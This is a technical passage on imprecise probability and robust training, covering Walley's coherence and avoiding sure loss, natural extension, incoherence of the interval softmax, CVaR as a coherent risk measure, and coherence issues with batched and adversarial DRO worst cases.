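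For example, a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. After the forecaster reports an interval, the user tosses a coin to choose its lower or upper end and applies the logarithmic score to that end. The forecaster calculates the expected score for the lower end using a probability of 0.6, and for the upper end using 0.8. Reporting the interval honestly gives an average expected score of −0.587, compared with −0.611 for reporting 0.7 as both ends. Any other interval also does worse than the honest one. If the user had instead announced that they would always average the two ends, the honest interval and the single number 0.7 would have had the same score.

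The remedy works only if the forecaster adopts the user's rules when judging a report and the user can state those rules before seeing the forecast. Together, the announced rules must also reveal the whole set. Two endpoints are enough to describe a credal set over two labels, but a set over ten labels can have a much more complicated shape.

A randomised score can give a forecaster a reason to report an existing set honestly, but it does not ensure that the set is the right size. Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 every day, and a program is trained to adjust both ends of an interval to maximise the average score on past weather. The average score is highest when both ends are at 0.7, so training shrinks the interval to a point, just as the bounds of credal-set networks collapsed at δ = 1.

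## What coherence requires of the bounds

Checking whether lower and upper bounds are consistent with each other requires only the bounds, whereas coverage tests require a true distribution and scoring rules require outcomes. Imprecise probability theory has two conditions for this consistency, avoiding sure loss and coherence. Peter Walley justified both with an argument about bets.

### Bounds as prices

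A *gamble* is a reward whose size depends on the outcome. Rewards are measured in units of utility, so twice the reward is worth twice as much. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, treats the lower expectation of a gamble as a buying price and the upper expectation as a selling price. Suppose a bet pays 1 if an image is an A, and the bounds on its expectation are 0.5 and 0.7, as for the three networks in the earlier example. Someone with these bounds buys the bet at 0.45 and sells it at 0.75. At 0.6, the bounds require neither buying nor selling.

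One objection to sets was that someone who cannot justify one exact probability now has to justify two exact bounds. Walley replies that the bounds need not be as tight as possible. A historian can place Aristotle's life between 400 and 300 BC without claiming that either date is exact.

Walley also objects to treating the two prices as limits on an unknown true probability, because he thinks no such probability exists in most problems. Coverage tests assume that one does. He accepts this assumption in some cases, and an image labeled by many annotators is plausibly one of them. The conditions below apply whether or not a true probability exists.

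### Avoiding sure loss

Write $\underline{P}(f)$ for the stated lower bound on a gamble f. An upper bound of u on f is the same as a lower bound of −u on −f, so lower bounds are enough. Buying f at its lower bound brings a gain of $f-\underline{P}(f)$. The bounds *avoid sure loss* if, for all gambles $f_1,\dots,f_n$ with stated bounds and all amounts $\lambda_i\ge 0$,

$$\max_{\omega}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\big[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)\big]\ \ge\ 0,$$

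where ω is the outcome. In other words, no combination of these purchases loses money whatever happens.

In an earlier example, applying the ordinary softmax separately to the two ends of each score range gave label B a lower probability of 0.42 and an upper probability of 0.11. Someone who uses these probabilities as betting prices buys the bet on B for 0.42, sells it for 0.11 and loses 0.31, whether or not the image is a B.

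Bounds on a finite number of gambles avoid sure loss exactly when at least one distribution satisfies all of them. Checking this is a linear programming problem. *Improved Linear Programming Methods for Checking Avoiding Sure Loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) compared three ways of solving it. All three were about equally fast on small problems, but on large ones the paper's improved primal-dual method was at least three times faster than the others.

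Avoiding sure loss is a weak condition. Pelessoni and Vicig point out in *Convex Imprecise Previsions* that it allows the lower bound on a gamble to be below the gamble's smallest possible value. For example, a person could refuse to pay anything for a bet that always returns 1 and still avoid sure loss.

### Coherence

*Coherence* allows one more transaction, the sale of some gamble $f_0$ at its own buying price. For all choices of gambles and amounts,

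$$\max_{\omega}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\big[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)\big]-\lambda_0\big[f_0(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_0)\big]\Big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

If the bounds avoid sure loss but fail this condition, the person's other prices commit them to paying more for $f_0$ than its stated price.

Suppose an engineer takes the upper probability of 0.7 for A from the three networks and adds the lower probabilities of B and C to get a lower probability of 0.2 for "B or C". Selling the bet on A at 0.7 has the same result in every outcome as buying the bet on "B or C" at 0.3. The engineer is therefore willing to pay 0.3 for a bet they priced at 0.2, so the bounds are not coherent. They still avoid a sure loss, since the distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) satisfies both bounds. Raising 0.2 to 0.3, the lowest probability that any of the networks gives "B or C", makes the bounds coherent.

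If the bounds cover every gamble, Walley reduces coherence to three rules:

$$\underline{P}(f)\ge\min_\omega f(\omega),\qquad \underline{P}(\lambda f)=\lambda\,\underline{P}(f)\ \text{ for }\lambda>0,\qquad \underline{P}(f+g)\ge\underline{P}(f)+\underline{P}(g).$$

For upper expectations, the last inequality is reversed. With the three networks, losses of (0, 1, 5) and (0, 5, 1) on A, B and C have upper expectations of 1.6 and 2.1. Their sum, (0, 6, 6), has an upper expectation of 3.0, less than the 3.7 obtained by adding the two upper expectations, because the two maxima come from different networks.

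### The lower envelope theorem

According to the *lower envelope theorem*, bounds are coherent exactly when there is a set ℳ of distributions for which

$$\underline{P}(f)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}}\mathbb{E}_p[f]\quad\text{for every gamble } f \text{ with a stated bound.}$$

One direction, that bounds which are minima over ℳ are coherent, has a short proof. Take any combination of bets from the definition of coherence, and let $p_0$ be a member of ℳ under which $f_0$ has its lowest expectation, $\underline{P}(f_0)$. Under $p_0$, the sale of $f_0$ has an expected gain of zero. Each purchase has an expected gain of $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[f_i]-\underline{P}(f_i)$, which is at least zero because $\underline{P}(f_i)$ is the lowest expectation of $f_i$ over ℳ. The combination therefore has an expected gain of at least zero, so it cannot lose in every outcome.

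For the other direction, let ℳ contain every distribution that satisfies all the stated bounds. If the expectation of some $f_0$ were above $\underline{P}(f_0)$ under every distribution in ℳ, a combination of the other bets would justify a higher price for $f_0$, which coherence rules out. Such a combination exists by linear programming duality.

Bounds are coherent if each is computed as an exact minimum or maximum over the same set. This holds for worst-case losses in training as well as for predictions. If an optimiser stops short of the true maximum, coherence has to be shown separately.

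### Natural extension

*Natural extension* takes bounds that avoid sure loss and computes the tightest bound that they imply for any other gamble f:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\max\Big\{\alpha:\ f-\alpha\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\big[f_i-\underline{P}(f_i)\big]\ \text{for some }\lambda_i\ge0\Big\}=\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[f]:\ \mathbb{E}_p[f_i]\ge\underline{P}(f_i)\ \text{for all } i\Big\}.$$

The natural extension of the bounds to f is the highest price for f that the existing bets can justify, which is also the lowest expectation of f among the distributions that satisfy the bounds. It leaves coherent bounds unchanged and tightens incoherent ones until they are coherent.

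In Walley's football example, a user judges that the home team probably will not win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. The distributions over win, draw and loss that satisfy these judgements form a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The probability of a win is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2.

The bets lead to the same lower bound. The user accepts a bet that gains 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw, and another that gains 1 on a draw and loses 1 on a loss. Two thirds of the first plus one third of the second gains 2/3 on a win and loses 1/3 otherwise, which is the same as buying a bet that pays 1 on a win for 1/3.

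A user who passes on only the intervals for the three results (1/3 to 1/2, 1/4 to 1/2 and 0 to 1/3) loses some information. The intervals allow (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which makes a draw more probable than a win. The lower expectation of the first bet drops from 0 to −1/6, although the probability bounds for every event stay the same. An engineer who replaces a hull with a box loses information in the same way. The bounds are coherent before and after the replacement, so coherence does not favour the hull or the box.

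### Two tests for intervals

If a model gives each label k an interval from $l_k$ to $u_k$, with $l_k\le u_k$, two simple tests replace the search for a distribution. The bounds avoid sure loss if and only if

$$\sum_k l_k\ \le\ 1\ \le\ \sum_k u_k.$$

If the lower bounds added up to 1.1, buying a bet on every label would cost 1.1 and return 1. Coherence also requires every bound to be attainable, meaning that some distribution within all the intervals reaches it. For label k to have probability $u_k$, the other labels must share $1-u_k$, which is possible only if their lower bounds add up to no more than that. The same reasoning applies to $l_k$, so the second test is

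$$u_k+\sum_{j\ne k}l_j\ \le\ 1\ \le\ l_k+\sum_{j\ne k}u_j\quad\text{for every } k.$$

When intervals pass the first test but fail the second, natural extension repairs them:

$$l_k^*=\max\Big(l_k,\ 1-\sum_{j\ne k}u_j\Big),\qquad u_k^*=\min\Big(u_k,\ 1-\sum_{j\ne k}l_j\Big).$$

For this repair, Wang and colleagues cite a 1994 paper on probability intervals by Luis de Campos, Juan Huete and Serafín Moral.

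The lowest and highest probabilities over several networks always pass both tests. The network that gives label k its lowest probability, $l_k$, gives the other labels probabilities that add up to $1-l_k$. None of these is above the upper bound for its label, so $l_k+\sum_{j\ne k}u_j$ is at least 1. Likewise, the network that gives k its highest probability, $u_k$, gives every other label at least its lower bound, so $u_k+\sum_{j\ne k}l_j$ is at most 1. In the example, the upper bound of 0.7 for A plus the lower bounds of 0.1 for B and C comes to 0.9. The argument holds for any number of networks, however badly trained. It applies to the credal wrapper, as *probly* implements it, and to CreDRO, since both use these minima and maxima.

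Belief functions, which random-set networks predict, are coherent too. The probability of a set S falls to the belief in S when the mass of every set that includes a label outside S is assigned to such a label. Only the masses of sets inside S then count toward its probability, and their total is the belief in S. In the earlier example, assigning the mass of 0.4 on {A, B} to B brings the probability of A down to its belief of 0.5.

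The raw outputs of a random-set network can be incoherent. In the example with a negative mass, beliefs of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B imply a belief of at least 0.9 in {A, B}, but the network returned 0.8. Setting the negative mass to zero raises this belief to 0.9, which natural extension also gives.

Replacing negative masses with zero does not always give the same result as natural extension. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues take the lowest probability of each event over several forecasts in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025). They convert these minima to masses and replace any negative masses with zero "to ensure a coherent lower probability". The minima were already coherent by the lower envelope theorem, and a negative mass only means that the minima do not form a belief function.

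Suppose three forecasts are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Every pair of labels has a lower probability of 0.5, and every single label has a lower probability of 0. Each pair therefore gets a mass of 0.5, and the set of all three labels gets −0.5. Setting the negative mass to zero leaves a total of 1.5. If the program then rescales the masses to add up to 1, the upper probability of each label rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although no forecast gave any label more than 0.5.

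### How the interval softmax fails

*CreINNs* (2024) introduced the interval softmax and lists a non-empty credal set among the function's properties. The bounds therefore avoid sure loss, but they can still be incoherent. The numbers below were calculated from the published formula and are not results reported by Wang and colleagues.

| Labels | Label | Score range | Interval softmax | After natural extension |
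|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Two | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three | A | −1 to 1 | 0.16 to 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Three | B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three | C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the two-label case, B has a probability of exactly 0.5, so only (0.5, 0.5) fits both intervals. The upper bound for A plus the lower bound for B is 1.23, which fails the second test. A two-label network could avoid the problem by computing only the interval for A and subtracting it from 1 to get the interval for B, but this does not work with three labels.

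The failure comes from unequal score ranges. Raising A's score while the others stay at their midpoints lowers the other labels' probabilities, possibly below their own lower bounds if their score ranges are narrow. When all the half-lengths equal h, the intervals are always coherent, because raising A's score by h has the same effect as lowering all the other scores by h, and the others' intervals are wide enough to allow that. This is why the earlier example with midpoints of 2, 1 and 0 and half-lengths of 0.5 was coherent. However, the training loss does not keep the half-lengths equal.

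The version of the formula Tolloso and Bacciu print for their graph networks always gives coherent bounds, because it moves the other scores to the opposite ends of their ranges. Each bound is then the exact minimum or maximum probability over all the scores in the ranges. In the two-label case, this version gives both labels the interval from 0.27 to 0.73.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* describes unattainable bounds as "redundant" and refines them. Wang and colleagues likewise repair the intervals before choosing a label or measuring entropy, and repair each network's intervals before averaging them in an ensemble. Averages of coherent bounds are coherent, as Nakharutai and colleagues note, so the ensemble's intervals need no further repair.

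The training loss, however, uses the unrepaired bounds. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that the loss for a bound equals the cross-entropy of any distribution in the credal set that gives the correct label a probability equal to that bound. In the two-label case, the set contains no such distribution. If the correct label is A, the upper bound contributes a loss of 0.31 and the lower bound 1.31, but the only distribution in the set is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Widening the score range for A changes the loss but not the repaired prediction.

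### Coherent bounds that are useless or wrong

The set of all distributions is coherent but gives no information about the image. A set containing a single distribution is also coherent, even if that distribution assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label.

Coherent sets from real networks often exclude the true distribution too. The credal wrapper's intervals are always coherent, but on CIFAR-10H they excluded more than half of the annotators' vote distributions. The averaged intervals of a credal deep ensemble are also coherent, even when its networks disagree so much that none of their own intervals is close to the average.

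### Whether the argument needs bets

An image classifier never buys or sells a bet, so the threat of a sure loss seems to give its designer no reason to care about coherence. Walley calls buying and selling gambles "somewhat artificial" and uses them only to give the bounds a simple meaning. He points instead to the bounds' role in ordinary decisions, where one action is preferable to another if its utility minus the other's has a positive lower expectation.

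A second objection concerns the assumption that rewards can be added and scaled freely. In 1953 Maurice Allais described choices that conflict with it. Many people prefer one million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No assignment of utilities to the three amounts is consistent with both preferences.

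In *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, Miranda and Zaffalon (2022) rebuild desirability theory with rewards in money and allow other rules for deciding which bets follow from those already accepted. Pelessoni and Vicig study a weaker condition than coherence, under which the price of ten units of a gamble can be less than ten times the price of one.

Neither objection removes the need for coherence in a classifier, because the lower envelope theorem also supports it without any bets. Expectations are linear, so expected losses add and scale regardless of how people value money. If the bounds are incoherent, at least one of them is not the true minimum or maximum over the distributions that satisfy them all, so a worst case computed from that bound is wrong. In the two-label case, suppose a decision incurs a loss of 10 if the image is an A and 0 otherwise. The stated upper bound gives a worst-case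 expected loss of 7.3, but the only distribution that satisfies the bounds gives 5.

Such an error can change a decision. Suppose the score for A ranges from −4 to 2 and the score for B is fixed at 0. The interval softmax gives A an upper probability of 0.88 and B a probability of exactly 0.73. A program that picks the label with the highest upper probability picks A. After the repair, the only remaining distribution is (0.27, 0.73), so the program picks B.

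When bounds are incoherent but avoid sure loss, using them unrepaired can only err by overstating the worst case, because natural extension can only narrow the intervals. The estimate is then less precise but still cautious. A program that searches all the distributions within the intervals finds the correct worst case without a separate repair. If the bounds incur sure loss, no distribution satisfies them all, so the program has no solution.

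## Coherence when the distributions are not listed

A program can go through the forecasts of 20 networks one by one, but the uncertainty sets used in training are usually far too large for that. With CVaR at δ = 0.5 and 50,000 examples, the corners of the set are the uniform distributions over half of the examples, and there are about $10^{15{,}049}$ ways to choose the half. In P-DRO, the set contains every distribution over texts and labels that a language model can represent within a KL limit, and there is no practical way even to test whether a given distribution belongs to it. The lower envelope theorem still applies without a list if every bound is the exact minimum or maximum over the same set, so whether the bounds are coherent depends on what the program computes.

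### Exact worst cases

The short proof of the lower envelope theorem uses a member of the set with an extreme expectation, but does not depend on which member it is. The exact upper expectation $\overline{E}(f)$ over any non-empty set is therefore coherent, even if no member attains it and the expected values only approach it. Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, derive the same result for the sets of scenarios that financial firms use to assess risk.

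The set does not have to be convex, since adding mixtures of its members does not change the bounds. This matters for P-DRO because a language model usually cannot represent a mixture of two of its distributions with a single setting of its parameters.

The theorem assumes that f is bounded. Cross-entropy is unbounded in general, but it is bounded on any finite dataset where the network gives every correct label a positive probability. For quantities that can be infinite, *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) adds a continuity axiom.

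### From a formula back to its set

Coherence also has a second origin, in finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have. For a measure R and uncertain losses X and Y, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
&R(X+c)=R(X)+c, && R(\lambda X)=\lambda R(X)\ \text{ for }\lambda\ge0,\\
&R(X)\le R(Y)\ \text{ if } X\le Y \text{ in every outcome}, && R(X+Y)\le R(X)+R(Y).
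\end{aligned}$$

If R(X) is the reserve that a firm holds against X, the last property means that merging two portfolios never increases the total reserve they need. Pelessoni and Vicig proved that the measures with these four properties are exactly the coherent upper expectations. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) rewrote both theories in terms of losses and based their treatment of robust training on this equivalence. They call it "hallucinated ambiguity" when an engineer deliberately replaces a single empirical distribution with a set of distributions.

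Conversely, each upper expectation corresponds to exactly one closed convex set of expectations, as T'Joens and colleagues note. That set consists of every Q with $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le R(f)$ for all f. One can therefore tell whether a formula is the worst case over some set by checking the four properties, without identifying the set's members.

The coherence of CVaR can be checked from the earlier formula, which adds a threshold η to the average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) divided by δ, and takes the lowest such sum over all η. Adding c to every loss adds c to both the best threshold and the CVaR. Doubling the losses doubles both. Raising a loss cannot lower the CVaR. If η₁ and η₂ are the best thresholds for two lists of losses, then η₁ + η₂ is a possible threshold for their sum. Since max(a + b, 0) is at most max(a, 0) + max(b, 0), the CVaR of the sum is at most the sum of the two CVaRs.

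CVaR has all four properties, so a corresponding set exists, and we can work out its members from the formula. Take eight examples, δ = 0.5, and a loss of 1 on one example and 0 on the others. CVaR is the average of the four highest losses, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which is 1/4. No member of the set can therefore give this example a weight above 1/4, the same cap that was used to define CVaR. Every weighting that stays within the cap is also a member, because its expected loss never exceeds the CVaR. Löhr and colleagues accordingly call CVaR a coherent upper prevision.

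The related *value at risk* fails the test. At a level of 40 per cent, it is the smallest number that the loss exceeds in at most 40 per cent of cases. Suppose three labels are equally likely, and a seller offers three bets that each pay out 1 on a different label. Each bet pays out in only a third of cases, so its value at risk is 0. A seller who used these values as prices would give away all three bets and pay out 1 whatever the label. Pelessoni and Vicig proved that value at risk, which was in common use, can incur a sure loss in this way.

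The four properties are enough only if the formula covers every possible loss, or at least all sums and multiples of the losses it covers. Suppose a program gives upper probabilities for only three events, "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C", and each is 0.6. The program violates none of the four properties, because none of them relates these three bets to one another. But someone who sells all three bets at these prices collects 1.8 and loses 0.2, because two of the bets pay 1 each whichever label is correct.

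An engineer who has a program that computes the worst case, but no formula for it, can still test it for coherence. Doubling all the losses should double the reported worst case, and adding 1 to every loss should add 1 to it. Failing either test proves incoherence, but a program that passes both could still fail on losses the engineer didn't try.

### Separate searches

The published theorems apply to exact worst cases, but a neural adversary only searches for one and may not find it. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem guarantees that the simultaneous updates of classifier and adversary converge, or even that an equilibrium exists. The arguments below about searches, stored distributions and changing batches are derived from the theorems using invented numbers, and are not experimental results.

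If a search stops at some member of the set, the expected loss under that member is at most the true worst case. Such a value is an *inner approximation*. A single value can be too low, but several together can also contradict each other. Suppose the members of a set give an event A probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. A search for the upper probability of A starts at a member that gives A a probability of 0.3, makes no progress and returns 0.3. A search for the upper probability of the complement gets stuck at a member that gives A a probability of 0.7, so it also returns 0.3. Both numbers are correct probabilities under members of the set, but no distribution satisfies both as upper bounds, because the probabilities of A and its complement must sum to 1. Someone who sold bets on both at these prices, with a payout of 1 for the winning bet, would receive 0.6 and pay out 1.

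This matters little within a training step, which needs only one distribution for the current losses. It matters when someone compares or combines the results of different searches. Suppose each of two candidate networks has its own adversary, with these expected losses:

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Network 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Network 2 has a lower loss than network 1 under both adversaries. But if an engineer tests each network only against its own adversary, network 1 has a loss of 0.5 and network 2 has a loss of 0.6, so network 1 appears more robust because its adversary is weaker.

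### Errors in the safe direction

An *outer approximation* errs the other way, so every reported upper bound U(f) is at least as high as the true one. Any member Q of the set then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\le\overline{E}(f)\le U(f)\quad\text{for every } f.$$

Bounds avoid sure loss if at least one distribution satisfies all of them. Every distribution in the set satisfies the outer bounds, so outer bounds always avoid sure loss, no matter how uneven their errors are.

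Outer bounds may still be incoherent. In the example with event A, suppose a program reports 0.75 for a bet that pays 1 on A and 1.45 for a bet that pays 2. The true values are 0.70 and 1.40, so both reports err outward, but they are incoherent because the second is not twice the first. Natural extension lowers 0.75 to 0.725, half of 1.45. It never lowers an outer bound below the true value, because every distribution in the original set satisfies the bounds.

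The formula determines whether an unfinished calculation gives a value below or above the exact one. For the eight losses from the earlier example and δ = 0.5, the exact CVaR is 1.05. A search over weights that is still at the training distribution gives 0.60. A search over thresholds that has reached only η = 0.6 gives 0.6 + (0.4 + 1.6)/4 = 1.10. Any allowed weights give an inner bound and any threshold gives an outer one, so the gap between the two results is the most that either can differ from the exact value.

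The corresponding formula for a Wasserstein ball has a penalty γ in place of the threshold, and any fixed γ gives a value at or above the true worst-case loss. However, the formula also requires a search for the worst change to each input, and stopping that search early lowers the result. The computed value can therefore be above or below the true worst case. Neural adversaries like the one in P-DRO provide only a lower bound.

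### One stored pool

A simple repair for separate searches is to save every distribution that any search has found and answer each question with the highest expected value over this whole pool. The answers are then exact maxima over one finite set, so they are coherent. Each answer is at least as high as the one from the separate search, because the pool includes the distribution found by that search. No answer is above the true worst case, because all the stored distributions belong to the original set.

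In the example with event A, one distribution in the pool gives A a probability of 0.3 and another gives it 0.7. The upper probabilities of A and its complement are therefore both 0.7, which is exact. With more than two outcomes, mixtures of the stored distributions usually fill only part of the original set. The bounds are then coherent for this smaller set but provide no guarantee for a deployment distribution outside it.

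Ensemble methods already build predictive sets this way, with the trained networks as the pool. Löhr and colleagues note that computing exact bounds over all plausible networks is infeasible, so every practical method must approximate them. Their KL ball around the local evidence needs no search, because a program can compute its extremes directly.

With a stored pool, one error can still make the worst-case loss too high. Each expected loss is estimated from a limited number of validation examples, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* considers this setting in finance and notes that the value of the maximum matters there, not which distribution attains it. Suppose ten stored distributions all have a true expected loss of 0.60, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation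 of 0.05. The highest estimate then averages about 0.68. This overestimate can hide the shortfall from an incomplete search, but the two errors do not reliably cancel.

### Averages over batches

Mini-batches also give values that are too low, but without the contradictions that separate searches produce. For example, one batch could contain the four smallest of the eight losses (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) and another the four largest (0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 2.2). At δ = 0.5, the CVaR of each batch is the average of its two highest losses, which is 0.20 for the first and 1.60 for the second. These average 0.90, while the CVaR of all eight losses is 1.05.

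The value of 0.90 is the exact worst case over a different set. Each batch has half of the total weight, and no example can have more than half of its batch's weight. Each example's overall weight is therefore at most 1/4, as for CVaR on all the data, but each batch must also keep a total of 1/2. This set lies inside the one for the full data, which also includes distributions that put all the weight on the second batch. The average is coherent because the sum of two separate maxima equals the maximum over all combinations of choices for the two batches.

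How much protection falls depends on the split. If each batch contains two of the four highest losses, the average is 1.05 and protection does not fall. Over all 35 ways of splitting the eight losses into two batches of four, the mean of this average is 1.02.

Levy and colleagues prove that the average over random batches never exceeds the value for the full data, for CVaR and the χ² objectives they study. This follows from the threshold formula, because the full calculation uses one threshold for all the data, while the batch calculation chooses the best threshold for each batch, which can lower the result but cannot raise it.

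The average CVaR over random batches is also coherent, and its uncertainty set is easy to describe in small cases. For the eight losses, the earlier average over batches of two drawn with replacement was 0.92. The CVaR of such a batch is its larger loss, which is the k-th smallest of the eight with probability (2k − 1)/64. The average therefore weights the losses from smallest to largest by 1/64, 3/64, 5/64 and so on up to 15/64. The uncertainty set consists of these eight weights in every possible order, and all mixtures of those orderings. The whole set satisfies the CVaR cap of 1/4, since no weight exceeds 15/64.

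*Spectral* risk measures weight losses by rank, giving a larger loss at least as much weight as a smaller one. CVaR is the spectral measure with a sharp cut-off, which random batches blur. Fröhlich and Williamson treat spectral measures as central because these offer a range of attitudes to risk between the average and the maximum loss. The other coherent measures that depend only on the loss distribution can be built from spectral ones, by a known theorem. Levy and colleagues use this theorem to extend their bound on the batch error of CVaR to other objectives.

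Coherence requires the program to treat every question the same way. If it divides the whole dataset into equal batches but changes the division between questions, the bounds may be incoherent. They still avoid sure loss, because each batch's CVaR is at least the batch's mean, so the training distribution satisfies every bound. A program that uses a single random batch for each question may not avoid sure loss. For example, it might estimate the upper expectation of the loss as 0.20 from a batch of the four smallest losses, and the lower expectation as 0.50 from a batch of the four largest.

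Levy and colleagues also developed an estimator that occasionally draws a much larger batch and uses it to correct the gradient. Its bias is as low as that of a large batch, but it needs much less computation on average. In their tests, the extra noise made it less practical than ordinary batches of a well-chosen size.

### A fixed penalty in place of a fixed radius

P-DRO and RP-DRO both replace the limit on the KL divergence with a penalty of fixed strength τ. Without any restriction on what the adversary can represent, the worst case for a loss f becomes

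$$V_\tau(f)=\max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\big\}=\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{f/\tau}\big],$$

where P is the training distribution. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 under P, and the loss is some stake if it happens and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for τ = 1.

| Stake | Value V | Value per unit of stake | Worst probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
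| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Doubling the stake from 1 to 2 raises the value from 0.62 to 1.43, whereas a coherent bound would rise to 1.24. Larger losses justify a larger penalty, so the adversary moves further from the training distribution. A fixed radius doesn't have this effect, because it amounts to a penalty of zero inside the ball and infinity outside, and doubling the losses doesn't change how much either matters.

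In their work on convex previsions, Pelessoni and Vicig generalise the envelope theorem to bounds of this kind, where each distribution has its own penalty, and call them *convex*. If the smallest penalty is zero, as it is here for Q = P, the bounds avoid sure loss and never exceed the largest possible loss. If all the penalties are zero, the bounds are coherent. Financial firms have a reason to prefer convex bounds, because selling a large holding quickly can lower its price, and the risk of a position then grows faster than its size. This reason does not apply to the average loss of a classifier.

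Natural extension is the wrong repair here because it turns the penalised worst case back into the ordinary average under P, which removes all the robustness. Ten bets with a stake of 0.1 each are worth 0.51 in total, so a seller who accepts that price cannot consistently ask 0.62 for the same payoff in a single bet. As the stakes shrink, the total falls to 0.50, which is the ordinary average. The same happens for every loss, because P is the only distribution that satisfies all the bounds. Any other distribution has a positive divergence and so violates the bound on some loss.

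The right repair is to let the penalty adjust. For a ball of radius ρ, the exact worst case is

$$\min_{\tau\ge0}\big\{V_\tau(f)+\tau\rho\big\}.$$

With ρ = 0.111, the best τ for a stake of 1 is 1, and the worst case is 0.73. For a stake of 2, the best τ is 2 and the worst case is 1.46, exactly twice as high. Keeping τ at 1 for the larger stake gives 1.43 + 0.11 = 1.54, which is above the true worst case. A program that adds τρ to the penalised value therefore gets an upper bound on the worst case over the ball even if τ is fixed, provided it finds the exact maximum in $V_\tau$.

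Levy and colleagues use the same relation for the χ² ball, and their results show why engineers may still prefer a fixed penalty. With a penalty, the batch error shrinks as 1/n, where n is the batch size, while their general bound for a fixed radius shrinks only about as fast as 1/√n. They also construct cases where larger batches do not reduce gradient noise for a fixed radius. Their method for a fixed radius searches over the penalty strength along with the model, and its guarantee requires more gradient computations than a fixed penalty does for the same accuracy.

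In training, a fixed penalty makes the choice between networks depend on the units of the loss. Suppose one network has a loss of 1 on half of the images and 0 on the rest, while another has a loss of 0.65 on every image. At τ = 1, their penalised worst cases are 0.62 and 0.65, so the first network is better. If all the losses double, the values become 1.43 and 1.30, and the second is better. A coherent worst case scales in proportion to the losses, so changing their units cannot reverse the ranking.

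The adversary also weakens as training reduces the losses. For the eight losses and τ = 1, the worst distribution has a KL divergence of 0.37 from the training data. If training halves all eight losses, the divergence falls to 0.08. An engineer would have to lower τ along with the losses to keep the same level of protection.

### Neural adversaries

Michel and colleagues already keep a pool of saved adversaries, which they use to decide when to stop P-DRO. The pool includes the initial adversary and excludes any whose estimated KL divergence from the data exceeds ln 10, the divergence of an adversary that spreads all its weight evenly over a tenth of the data. To compare two training runs with different settings, they merge the two pools and test both classifiers against all the adversaries, which prevents the mistake in the example with two networks.

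The stored weights must be normalized before the bounds are coherent. Each validation example has the weight $q_\psi/q_{\psi_0}$, the ratio of the current generative model to the initial one, and these ratios may not average 1. If they average 1.2, a loss of 1 on every example gives a reported worst case of 1.2, which is higher than any loss that can occur. Dividing each adversary's weights by their average turns them into a proper distribution over the validation examples, and the maximum over the pool is then coherent. Even without this correction, the pool avoids sure loss, because the initial adversary has a weight of 1 on every example and always passes the KL test, so the reported worst case is never below the ordinary average.

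To save memory, Michel and colleagues also use a version that keeps only the best classifier so far and compares it with each new one. Each comparison is fair because both classifiers are tested against the same adversaries. But the pool of adversaries grows during training, and a classifier that lost an early comparison might have won against the final pool. Worst-case losses recorded at different checkpoints come from different pools, so they are comparable only after being recomputed with the same one.

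In RP-DRO, the weights sum to 1 within each batch, so every stored adversary corresponds to a proper distribution as long as the batches stay the same. For evaluation, an engineer can remove the dependence on batches by normalising the scores over the whole validation set, which takes one pass through the data per adversary. The penalty in Michel and colleagues' published objective contains a constant. For a batch of n equally weighted examples, it adds τ ln n to the loss, so a network with zero loss would have a positive worst case. The constant does not affect the gradients, but it makes the objective's value unsuitable as a bound.

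For both methods, an evaluation is coherent if it drops the penalty, normalises the weights and uses one pool for every question, even if the adversaries did not come close to the true maximum in training. The pool can still be too small. On the film reviews, evaluating with P-DRO's pool failed to identify a much better classifier that training had produced.

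## Sequences, updating and language models

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas an image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. No program can store bounds for all of them, but a program can compute the probability of any given text by multiplying the model's next-token probabilities. With several models, one must also choose whether a single model applies to the whole text or a different model may apply at each token.

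### One model throughout or a new one at each token

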